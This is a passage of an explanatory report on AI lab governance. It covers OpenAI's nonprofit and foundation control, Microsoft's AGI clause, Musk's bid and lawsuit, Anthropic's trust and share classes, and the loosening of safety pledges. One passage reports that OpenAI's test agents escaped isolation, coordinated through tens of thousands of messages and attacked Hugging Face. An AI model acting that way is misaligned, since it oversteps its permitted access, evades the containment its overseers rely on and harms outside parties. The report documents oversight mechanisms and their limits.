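Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and much more later, but its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Not For Private Gain quotes Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

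The nonprofit's board used its most important power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Three days later Microsoft announced that it would hire him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

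No investor had been able to overrule the board, so its legal power was real. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, held a licence to its technology and was willing to employ its staff. If the directors had held firm, they might have been left controlling a company with hardly any employees. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in much the same way four months later.

The directors also made a mistake by never giving employees a clear account of what Altman had done wrong, and the crisis threatened a planned share sale that would have made many employees rich. A better-prepared board might have won, so this failure doesn't prove that a nonprofit can never dismiss a popular chief executive. Later directors would still have good reason to hesitate.

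### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation should "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. It would own part of the company but have no more control over it than any other minority shareholder.

Investors had a direct interest in the change. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in an AI newsletter, reports that OpenAI no longer risked having to repay $26.6 billion once investors had accepted the new structure. OpenAI also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the nonprofit's role. The economist Luigi Zingales doubted that the old structure was much of an obstacle, since investors could still make 100 times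 their money. They may have worried more about a board that could dismiss the chief executive overnight. Either way, this is much clearer evidence of outside pressure than anything known about Amazon and Goodreads.

In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to keep its nonprofit in control but made no concession on the profit caps. OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise", and said its board had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the attorneys general more credit, saying the change followed their "engagement and prompting". Either could have gone to court, so OpenAI had a strong reason to listen.

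In the same month as the reversal, Not For Private Gain warned that a PBC's directors would not have to put the mission first unless the new company's certificate required it. The attorneys general negotiated over this and other points during the following months.

### The recapitalisation of October 2025

The recapitalisation turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group and abolished the profit caps. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also has a warrant for more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

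The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's board alone appoints the public benefit corporation's directors for as long as the foundation holds these shares, and it can also remove those directors.

Other shareholders also have some power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's certificate lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. If the removal passed, the foundation would choose the replacement.

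| Condition | What it does now | What it would do in a merger or takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Class N shares | Let the foundation appoint and remove the PBC's directors | A buyer of all the other shares still could not appoint a director |
| Foundation's written approval | Needed to change the stated mission, sell the company or sell material assets | The foundation could refuse a merger |
| Mission-only rule | PBC directors may consider only the mission on safety and security matters | Directors could not accept weaker safeguards in return for a higher price |
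| Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | A buyer would inherit the committee's rights unless the foundation agreed to change them |
| Advance notice | The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes | The attorney general would have time to investigate and go to court |
| The Charter | The PBC must publish it and use its principles | A buyer would inherit this duty, but the stop-and-assist promise is not in the certificate |

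These terms protect well against a hostile buyer. A company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on ordinary shares and still face a board that the foundation had chosen. The foundation must also approve changes that would particularly harm the Class N shares, "including by way of merger or otherwise". Delaware's courts have treated similar words as decisive, so a buyer probably could not cancel those shares through a merger agreement.

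A friendly sale would be easier. Under the memorandum, the foundation's board decides whether ever to give up the Class N shares, and almost all its members are also directors of the PBC. If they favoured a sale as company directors, they would then decide as charity directors whether to approve it. Charity law would still require a fair price and a decision that served the mission.

The attorney general cannot veto a sale just by objecting. But the 21 days do not begin until the foundation has supplied all the material facts, and California can hire experts at the foundation's expense. The memorandum is also stronger than a letter of intentions, because it is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

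The foundation's control does less to prevent a licence-and-hire deal than a sale. The foundation must approve a sale of material assets, but the memorandum does not mention licences, and nobody can stop employees from resigning.

#### The safety committee and its limits

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot be a director of the PBC. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety and security decisions.

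OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 document setting out the committee's authority. It also hasn't explained what it counts as a safety or security matter. Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not clearly covering lobbying, for example. On matters outside the rule, directors only have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as at any other PBC.

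The Charter has a similar weakness. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called it one of the "key concessions" her state had won, but changing it does not require the foundation's approval or advance notice to California. OpenAI could argue that it may revise the Charter as long as it continues to publish it.

The attorneys general, who are both elected, may not enforce every condition strictly. California's memorandum opens by praising OpenAI for creating thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of economic benefit a year. Obsolete describes the outcome as more political than legal, and cites reports that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the plan. Altman denied that the company would threaten to leave.

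### How Microsoft's rights stopped depending on AGI

Microsoft's original licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board had the power to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. If OpenAI had built it, the board could in principle have withheld it from Microsoft and chosen not to sell it at all. This was probably the strongest limit on any investor in OpenAI, because it would have applied just when the technology became most valuable and most dangerous.

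OpenAI gave up most of this protection in October 2025 to get Microsoft's consent to the recapitalisation. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran until 2032 and included AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when AGI was verified or in 2030, whichever came first (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI could also no longer decide alone that it had built AGI, because a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel verified AGI.

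OpenAI and Microsoft said on 27 February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would no longer depend on AGI either. They would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the two statements, concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) agreed. The April announcement did not mention the research methods, so the part of the clause that covers them may survive.

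The old clause gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early, since doing so would free the company from its largest investor. OpenAI could have fixed this serious flaw by having outsiders judge the claim, without also giving Microsoft rights to AGI. The foundation can still stop a dangerous release through its safety committee, but it can no longer keep AGI from Microsoft just because it thinks a private company should not own it.

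OpenAI has gained more freedom from Microsoft. It can now sell its products through any cloud company, and Amazon has said it plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. A lab with several large suppliers is harder for any one of them to control. This independence might have helped the nonprofit's board in 2023, but it does not give the board more power over managers who all want to grow faster.

### Musk's bid and his lawsuit

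On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. The board unanimously refused four days later, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale. The nonprofit had no shareholders, so Musk could not bypass the board by buying shares.

The refusal shows that the legal barrier worked, but not that the directors put the mission first. Musk ran a rival lab, was already suing OpenAI and wanted Altman gone, so a board that cared only about keeping Altman in his job would also have refused. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile bid. Not For Private Gain points out that if most of the foundation's directors are really loyal to the company, the foundation's powers mainly protect those directors from large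 shareholders such as Microsoft.

Musk's bid also made it harder to argue that the nonprofit's control was worth little. In January 2025, reports had put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, but it eventually received 26%. The attorneys general and their financial advisers were also pressing for fair treatment, so the bid was at most one reason for the increase.

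Musk's lawsuit might have settled a more important question, whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he, an early donor, gave his money. He argued that they had, and asked the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) valued the case at $150 billion. In May 2026 a federal jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026).

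The verdict was about timing and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. That question will remain open unless an appeal or another case decides it. The two attorneys general are best placed to bring another case. They agreed in 2025 not to object to the recapitalisation, but they can still sue if OpenAI breaks their conditions or if the information it gave them was wrong.

### The first year under the new terms

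Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found possible breaches of three, which concerned the mission-only rule, the resources given to the foundation, and the independence of the PBC's directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

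The best evidence that the foundation's powers matter came from Musk's trial. Kolter testified that the safety committee had formally asked for delays to two models and had held up others by requesting more information, and that nobody at the company had resisted. DeepMind's Ethics Board is not known to have done anything comparable. But Kolter did not say which models were involved or why the committee wanted more time, so the delays may have done OpenAI little harm.

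The most damaging evidence is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped and hacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop testing. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later.

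It is not known whether anyone told the safety committee about these earlier warnings. If the committee knew, it failed to prevent a foreseeable accident. Otherwise, its right to halt a release was of little use, because the models did the damage before OpenAI released them. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. In August it paused some training and testing until it had tightened security, a large enough sacrifice to suggest that safety still has some influence over its decisions.

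Not For Private Gain found no sign that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the foundation still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the foundation a "grantmaking organization", although its most important remaining power is over safety.

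OpenAI says the overlap between its boards avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success aligned. It calls the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Shared directors do know the company better than outsiders would, and the events of 2023 suggest that a board that knows too little can make bad decisions. But the charity is meant to be separate because it may sometimes need to refuse what the company wants.

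In September, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of those six, who joined in July, were the heads of Nubank and BNY, banks that were OpenAI customers. The attorneys general required that by late October 2026 a second director join Kolter in serving only on the foundation's board.

Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, announced on 9 September that he was joining the foundation's board and its safety committee (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 15% within three years, and does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable. He has the expertise that the committee's critics wanted. If he stays off the PBC's board, his appointment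 also meets the requirement for a second separate director.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it is also becoming more relevant. Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, some of its rivals may be close as well. OpenAI has not explained how it would decide whether a project qualified for its help. The promise is still on its website, but nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI would keep it.

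### What a public listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed for a public listing. It said it had not decided on the timing and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was considering a listing in 2027. In August, its finance chief told employees that it would be public in 2027 or sooner.

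A listing would not by itself end the foundation's control. The Class N shares would continue to exist, and new shareholders would gain the right to elect directors only if the foundation approved it. But investors and their bankers may ask for changes before they buy. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive. Any change that reduced the Class N rights would require advance notice to California, which gives the attorney general a chance to intervene before the shares go on sale.

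New shares would also dilute the foundation's ordinary stake. If it fell from 26% to 20%, the other shareholders could remove a director with about 83% of their shares instead of 90%. The foundation's growing wealth may matter more than this small change, because that wealth depends almost entirely on OpenAI's share price.

The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest US charity by estimated assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $27 billion of that was rights to more shares. A long delay to an important model could cost the foundation billions of dollars that it might otherwise spend on curing diseases. Its safety committee would then have to weigh a measurable charitable gain against a risk that is very hard to estimate. The old profit caps created a similar temptation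 because the nonprofit would have received everything above them, but only if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

### Is the foundation's control real?

Supporters of the settlement think nonprofit control has survived. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), from the office of Senator Chris Coons, says that a nonprofit "remains in control". On paper that is correct, since no other shareholder can appoint a director. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* disagrees, arguing that OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, regardless of its legal documents.

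The foundation's control is strong protection against an outside buyer, stronger than anything Ben & Jerry's or DeepMind had. It is much weaker protection against OpenAI's own managers, because the foundation directors who are meant to supervise the company are mostly the same people who sit on the company's board.

Dismissing the chief executive has also become harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) summarises evidence from one of Musk's expert witnesses, the law professor David Schizer, that this now takes two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors. Before, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Eight such directors were serving in September, so six would have to agree, and any three could keep Altman in place. The foundation could replace those directors first, but staff and investors would then have more time to organise against the dismissal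 than they had in 2023.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thinks the overlap between the boards matters less than it seems, because the foundation's directors have a legal duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce. That duty would help in an extreme case, such as a sale to a careless buyer, but less with ordinary decisions about how long to test a model, because a director could nearly always give a respectable reason for going ahead.

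A better test would be a decision that cost OpenAI a lot of money and that its managers opposed. The two delays Kolter described are the closest known examples, but he said nobody opposed them.

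## Could a buyer or investor override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust?

A buyer could not override the trust just by acquiring Anthropic's shares, and neither could Amazon or Google, which have invested heavily in the company. Anthropic's founders probably could, if enough employees agreed. The trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, much as OpenAI's foundation does for OpenAI. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the OpenAI board they are meant to supervise, while none of Anthropic's trustees sits on Anthropic's board.

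### How the trust gained its majority

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 as a purpose trust under Delaware law. Morley and colleagues trace the idea to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes the trust's job as helping to ensure that managers responsibly balance Anthropic's goals as a public benefit corporation. The trust does this through a single Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors.

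The trustees gained this power in stages that depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised, and they were promised a majority within four years, according to Longterm Wiki. The board has grown from five seats to seven, four of which belong to the trust. The trust seems to have filled the last of its four seats in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned the following month. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

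That vacancy left the trust without a working majority. Its three remaining directors were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties. The trust is entitled to a majority of the authorised seats, but it has a working majority only if it fills them.

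The trust has five seats, and its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees in October were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. One seat was vacant. Paul Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's foundation, was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024.

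### Who can change or end the trust's powers

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it expected the trustees to agree to most changes. But because the design was experimental, Anthropic also included "failsafe" provisions that allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic gave no figure at the time, though later accounts have put the threshold at 85%. At that level, shareholders with slightly more than 15% of the votes could have blocked such a change.

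A supermajority of Anthropic's investors could still terminate the trust arrangement in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) summarised an academic paper that rated the arrangement above OpenAI's. The paper identified this power as a key difference between the two. In Fried and Reiter's terms, the trustees were only partly insulated.

Anthropic amended its certificate in September, and loops found nothing in the new version that let shareholders override the trust. Shareholders could turn the Class T share into an ordinary one only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several classes. Any power to dismantle the trust therefore had to come from the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. Anthropic then filed that agreement and a separate founders' agreement with its registration statement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn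 chip notes*).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the people who can remove the trust's powers are now mostly people who work at Anthropic. Under the 2023 design, they were shareholders in general, and outside investors would have had a large say. The 85% figure comes from that design and is not a safe guide to the current one.

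### The five classes of shares

Anthropic's new structure takes effect when the company goes public. In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The filing lists five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | General vote | Special feature |
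|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% between them | The only class on sale to the public |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% | One share, which new issues of stock cannot dilute |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on a few specified matters |
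| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Generally becomes Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it |

The Class F share decides almost everything that goes to a general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic warns in the filing that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of such votes. Control depends on membership of the founders' company, and Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not a member, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

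The founders' voting power also depends little on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. At that ratio, each founder owns roughly 1.4%. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, after which they would together own about 2% of Anthropic and still control 50.1% of the general vote.

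This arrangement makes the founders less dependent on investors, but they still have reason to care about money. Reuters expected the listing to value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (*Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL). At that value, each founder would keep more than $4 billion after the donations.

Founder control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at their company, so at least five would have to leave. The trust's Class T share has no end date.

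### Four contests for control

The outcomes below are inferences from the voting percentages in the filing and from Delaware's rule that a merger needs approval from the board and a majority of the voting shares. These inferences assume that the trust has filled its four seats and that mergers count as general matters on which the Class F share carries a vote.

| Contest | Board | General shareholder vote | Who must consent |
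|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid | The bidder wins no seats if the founders are united | At most 49.9% for the bidder | The founders and the trust's directors |
| Founders want a merger, trust opposes it | 4–3 against | None, because the board has not approved the merger | The founders and the trust's directors, unless founders and employees first remove the trust's powers |
| Trust wants a merger, founders oppose it | 4–3 in favour | 50.1% against | The founders and the trust's directors |
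| A bid after founder control ends | The trust still elects four directors | Class A holders decide by majority | A Class A majority and the trust's directors |

#### A hostile bid

A bidder could buy all of Amazon's and Google's shares, which would then become Class A shares and gain votes. But Class A never has more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares it contains, so the bidder might own nearly the whole company and still be unable to elect a director. It also could not use the shortcut of acquiring a majority of the votes through a public offer unless the founders' company sold its share or voted with it.

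The weak point is that the founders must agree. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Suppose a bidder owns 60% of the Class A shares and everyone votes. While the founders agree, the bidder has about 30% of the general vote. If they deadlock, the bidder also gets 60% of the Class F votes and wins with 60% of the total. It could then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but the four chosen by the trust could still outvote them.

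#### A merger that the founders want and the trust opposes

The trust has no general vote on a merger, so it would have to rely on its directors. They could keep the proposal from reaching the shareholders by refusing to approve the merger agreement. The trust cannot give them orders, because directors owe their duties to the company, but it can replace a director who seems likely to give in. The founders could not outnumber the trust's directors by adding seats to the board, because the trust must have a majority however many seats there are.

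With one of the trust's seats empty, however, the board could split 3–3. Under the September certificate, the chief executive could break a tie only if free of any conflict of interest. It is unclear whether that rule survives the listing, and a merger might well create such a conflict. The trust would be unwise to depend on either point when it could appoint a fourth director.

The founders' better option would be to win over the employees and use their joint power over the trust. Employees' votes come from Class E shares, which they lose if they join a competitor. This keeps rivals from gathering votes by hiring Anthropic's staff. But employees may have a lot to gain from a high sale price, and the founders asking for their support would be their bosses.

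The September certificate also entitled the trust to advance notice if a majority of Anthropic's shares were about to change hands or the company planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model. Notice of a model transfer would help against a licence-and-hire deal. Notice gives the trust time to act through its directors, but does not itself give the trust a veto.

#### A merger that the trust wants and the founders oppose

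Here, even if the trust's directors approved the merger by four votes to three and every Class A shareholder supported it, the founders would defeat it by 50.1% to 49.9%. The merger would pass only if the founders' company deadlocked or switched to supporting it.

A board controlled by the trust could pressure the founders by dismissing them. This would weaken their voting control only if a founder who loses a job must also leave the founders' company. In that case, the board could end founder control by dismissing five of the seven and waiting 90 days. Otherwise, the founders could keep blocking mergers after they stopped running Anthropic.

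The directors could also try to license Anthropic's technology to the other company, which might not require a shareholder vote. But that company would probably want the staff too, and many of them might prefer to follow the founders.

#### After the founders lose control

Once the Class F share lapses, Class A shareholders alone decide general votes. A bidder with a majority of Class A shares could give shareholder approval to a merger and elect three directors. Electing all three could take three annual elections, because after the lapse Anthropic's board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, and each seat could fall in a different group.

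Even then, the trust's four directors could refuse the merger, and the trust would be the only body left with a veto. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point, so the rule for overriding the trust matters more once the founders leave. Without the founders' share, the employees would need a different partner or might be able to act alone, but the voting percentages don't establish either possibility.

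Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share. Reuters reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, directors would still have to follow the certificate's public benefit provisions. Enforcement would then depend mainly on shareholders, as at any PBC.

### How Amazon and Google can have influence without votes

Amazon may own no more than 12% of Anthropic, according to the contracts Rijo examined. At the valuation Reuters expected, a stake of that size would be worth $180 billion. Court filings from early 2025 put Google's stake at 14%, with a limit of 15%, but Anthropic has since raised a great deal of money, so the figure may have changed. Both companies hold Class N shares, so neither has general voting rights or elects a director. However, Microsoft gained considerable influence at OpenAI without electing a director.

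The conditions on investors' funding matter more than their lack of votes. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on whether Anthropic meets revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends on the amount of computing capacity involved. Anthropic has redacted the revenue targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are. If the trust's directors delayed an important model for six months and revenue fell short, Google might be able to withhold money without objecting to the delay.

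Anthropic also needs its investors' chips and cloud services. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion, and reports that the amended November filing put its total commitments at $895.4 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so at that rate it would take about 13 years to cover those commitments. Revenue is growing quickly, but Anthropic would still find it hard to pay these bills if it stopped releasing better models.

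Broadcom, another supplier, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for renting out chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic is in breach. A separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, most of it guaranteed by Broadcom, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, rents Anthropic capacity for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Elon Musk could cause Anthropic serious problems without owning any of it.

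But Amazon and Google also depend on Anthropic. They would hurt themselves by cutting off a company that owes them so much business and whose shares make up such a valuable holding for them. Anthropic can also bargain with several competing suppliers, which DeepMind could not do inside Google. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, which is only about 15% of its computing commitments but more than four times the funding that Google can tie to revenue.

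There is no public evidence that Amazon or Google has used its position to change a safety decision at Anthropic. They may not need to, because Anthropic's managers and the directors the trust elects know what the contracts require. The same financial pressure would exist even if the suppliers owned no shares.

### Is the trust a real check?

Anthropic's trustees have never publicly opposed its management, even when the company changed its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Critics reasonably wonder whether they ever will. According to testimony, OpenAI's safety committee asked for delays to two models, but nothing similar is known about Anthropic's trustees.

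Anthropic says the trustees have chosen directors and advise its leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and its effects on society. The trustees also contributed a closing commentary to the 2026 Public Benefit Report, in which Anthropic (2026) assessed its own progress. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take that progress "on faith". The commentary is some evidence that the trustees are paying attention, but an example of something they changed would be much stronger evidence.

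The trustees' silence is hard to interpret. Trustees who can replace most of the board may get their way in private, and a public quarrel might mean they had failed. But trustees who never asked for anything difficult would look the same from outside. Anthropic could help by reporting how often the trustees have objected to a decision and what happened next, without disclosing anything confidential about its models.

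Part of the disagreement comes from people overstating the trust's powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. But as Popular AI points out, Anthropic's filing says the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They cannot order the company to hold back a model. They can elect and remove directors to get a board that would, but that takes time.

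Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its recent appointments support this. The current trustees are experts in global health, national security, economics and physics, and the directors they have chosen are mostly experienced executives. None is known mainly for AI safety research, as Christiano is. People with this experience may be better at spotting a bad merger or a reckless chief executive than at judging whether a model's test results are reassuring, and they will have to rely on Anthropic's staff to explain those results.

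The trust's defenders can answer that directors need judgement and independence more than technical knowledge, because they can hire experts. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the directors the trust chose have a formal role in safety. Anthropic says that the trustees hold no equity and have no share in its profits, so they also have no financial reason to favour a sale or an early launch.

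But a company can offer trustees jobs as well as shares. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He may have been the best person for the job, and nothing suggests that he was a lenient trustee. But the trust would be more convincingly independent if its members had to wait a few years before working for the company.

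The critics have partly won their argument against secrecy. In early October, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, and the company published it by the end of the month. The agreement that set up DeepMind's Ethics Board is still secret.

Investors have a different complaint, that the founders and the trust leave public shareholders too little say. They are right, and the structure is designed to do this. Letting shareholders choose the board would make the company more accountable to them but easier for a buyer to take over. Anyone who buys Class A shares knows about the arrangement in advance, unlike the members of the public whom the trust is supposed to benefit. The public also has no vote, and under the 2023 design the company and groups of long-standing shareholders, not the public, could enforce the trust.

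The power to override the trustees is the hardest feature to judge. The dispute at Ben & Jerry's suggests that guardians who choose their own successors may go wrong, so it makes sense to let somebody remove them. Founders and employees also know more about Anthropic's models than outside investors do, and many joined because they cared about safety. But they are the people the trust is meant to check, and they are likely to act together in a crisis. Almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman when its board dismissed him in 2023. If Anthropic's staff felt the same way about their founders, the trust might lose its powers the first time it tried to use them.

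## Do safety pledges last longer at AI labs that are not sold?

Safety pledges do not reliably last longer at AI labs that are not sold. Nobody has bought Anthropic or OpenAI, yet both have weakened important safety pledges. OpenAI stopped banning military use of its models in 2024, and in April 2025 it reserved the right to loosen its own safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Both labs have powerful investors, but neither had a new owner who could have ordered these changes. Anthropic has also kept one pledge in a dispute with the American government, despite serious consequences.

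### How Anthropic's commitment to pause became conditional

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers frontier safety, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic promised to have stricter safeguards ready before its models became dangerous enough to need them. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, interprets this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment, and notes that it lasted through version 2.2.

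The commitment was always conditional. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another lab passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

Anthropic also made several smaller changes, listed in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it doubled the maximum time between full evaluations to six months, because the old schedule had forced its teams to rush. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and put ASL-3 into effect the same month.

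Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. It also added requirements, including a new threshold for models that can speed up AI research. But the May 2025 change relaxed a standard just as Anthropic had to meet it, and nobody outside the company had to approve the change.

The rewrite of February 2026, version 3.0, went much further. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it: tests could no longer clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards. For example, researchers at RAND, a think tank, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety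 pauses*.

Anthropic kept its strictest standards in the new policy, but as recommendations to the whole industry. It wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It published its own plans as a roadmap of goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress, but that obligation now depends on its rivals.

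| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every close rival can show that its models are safe | Match those rivals' safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A careless rival is close behind | Nothing definite, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause |

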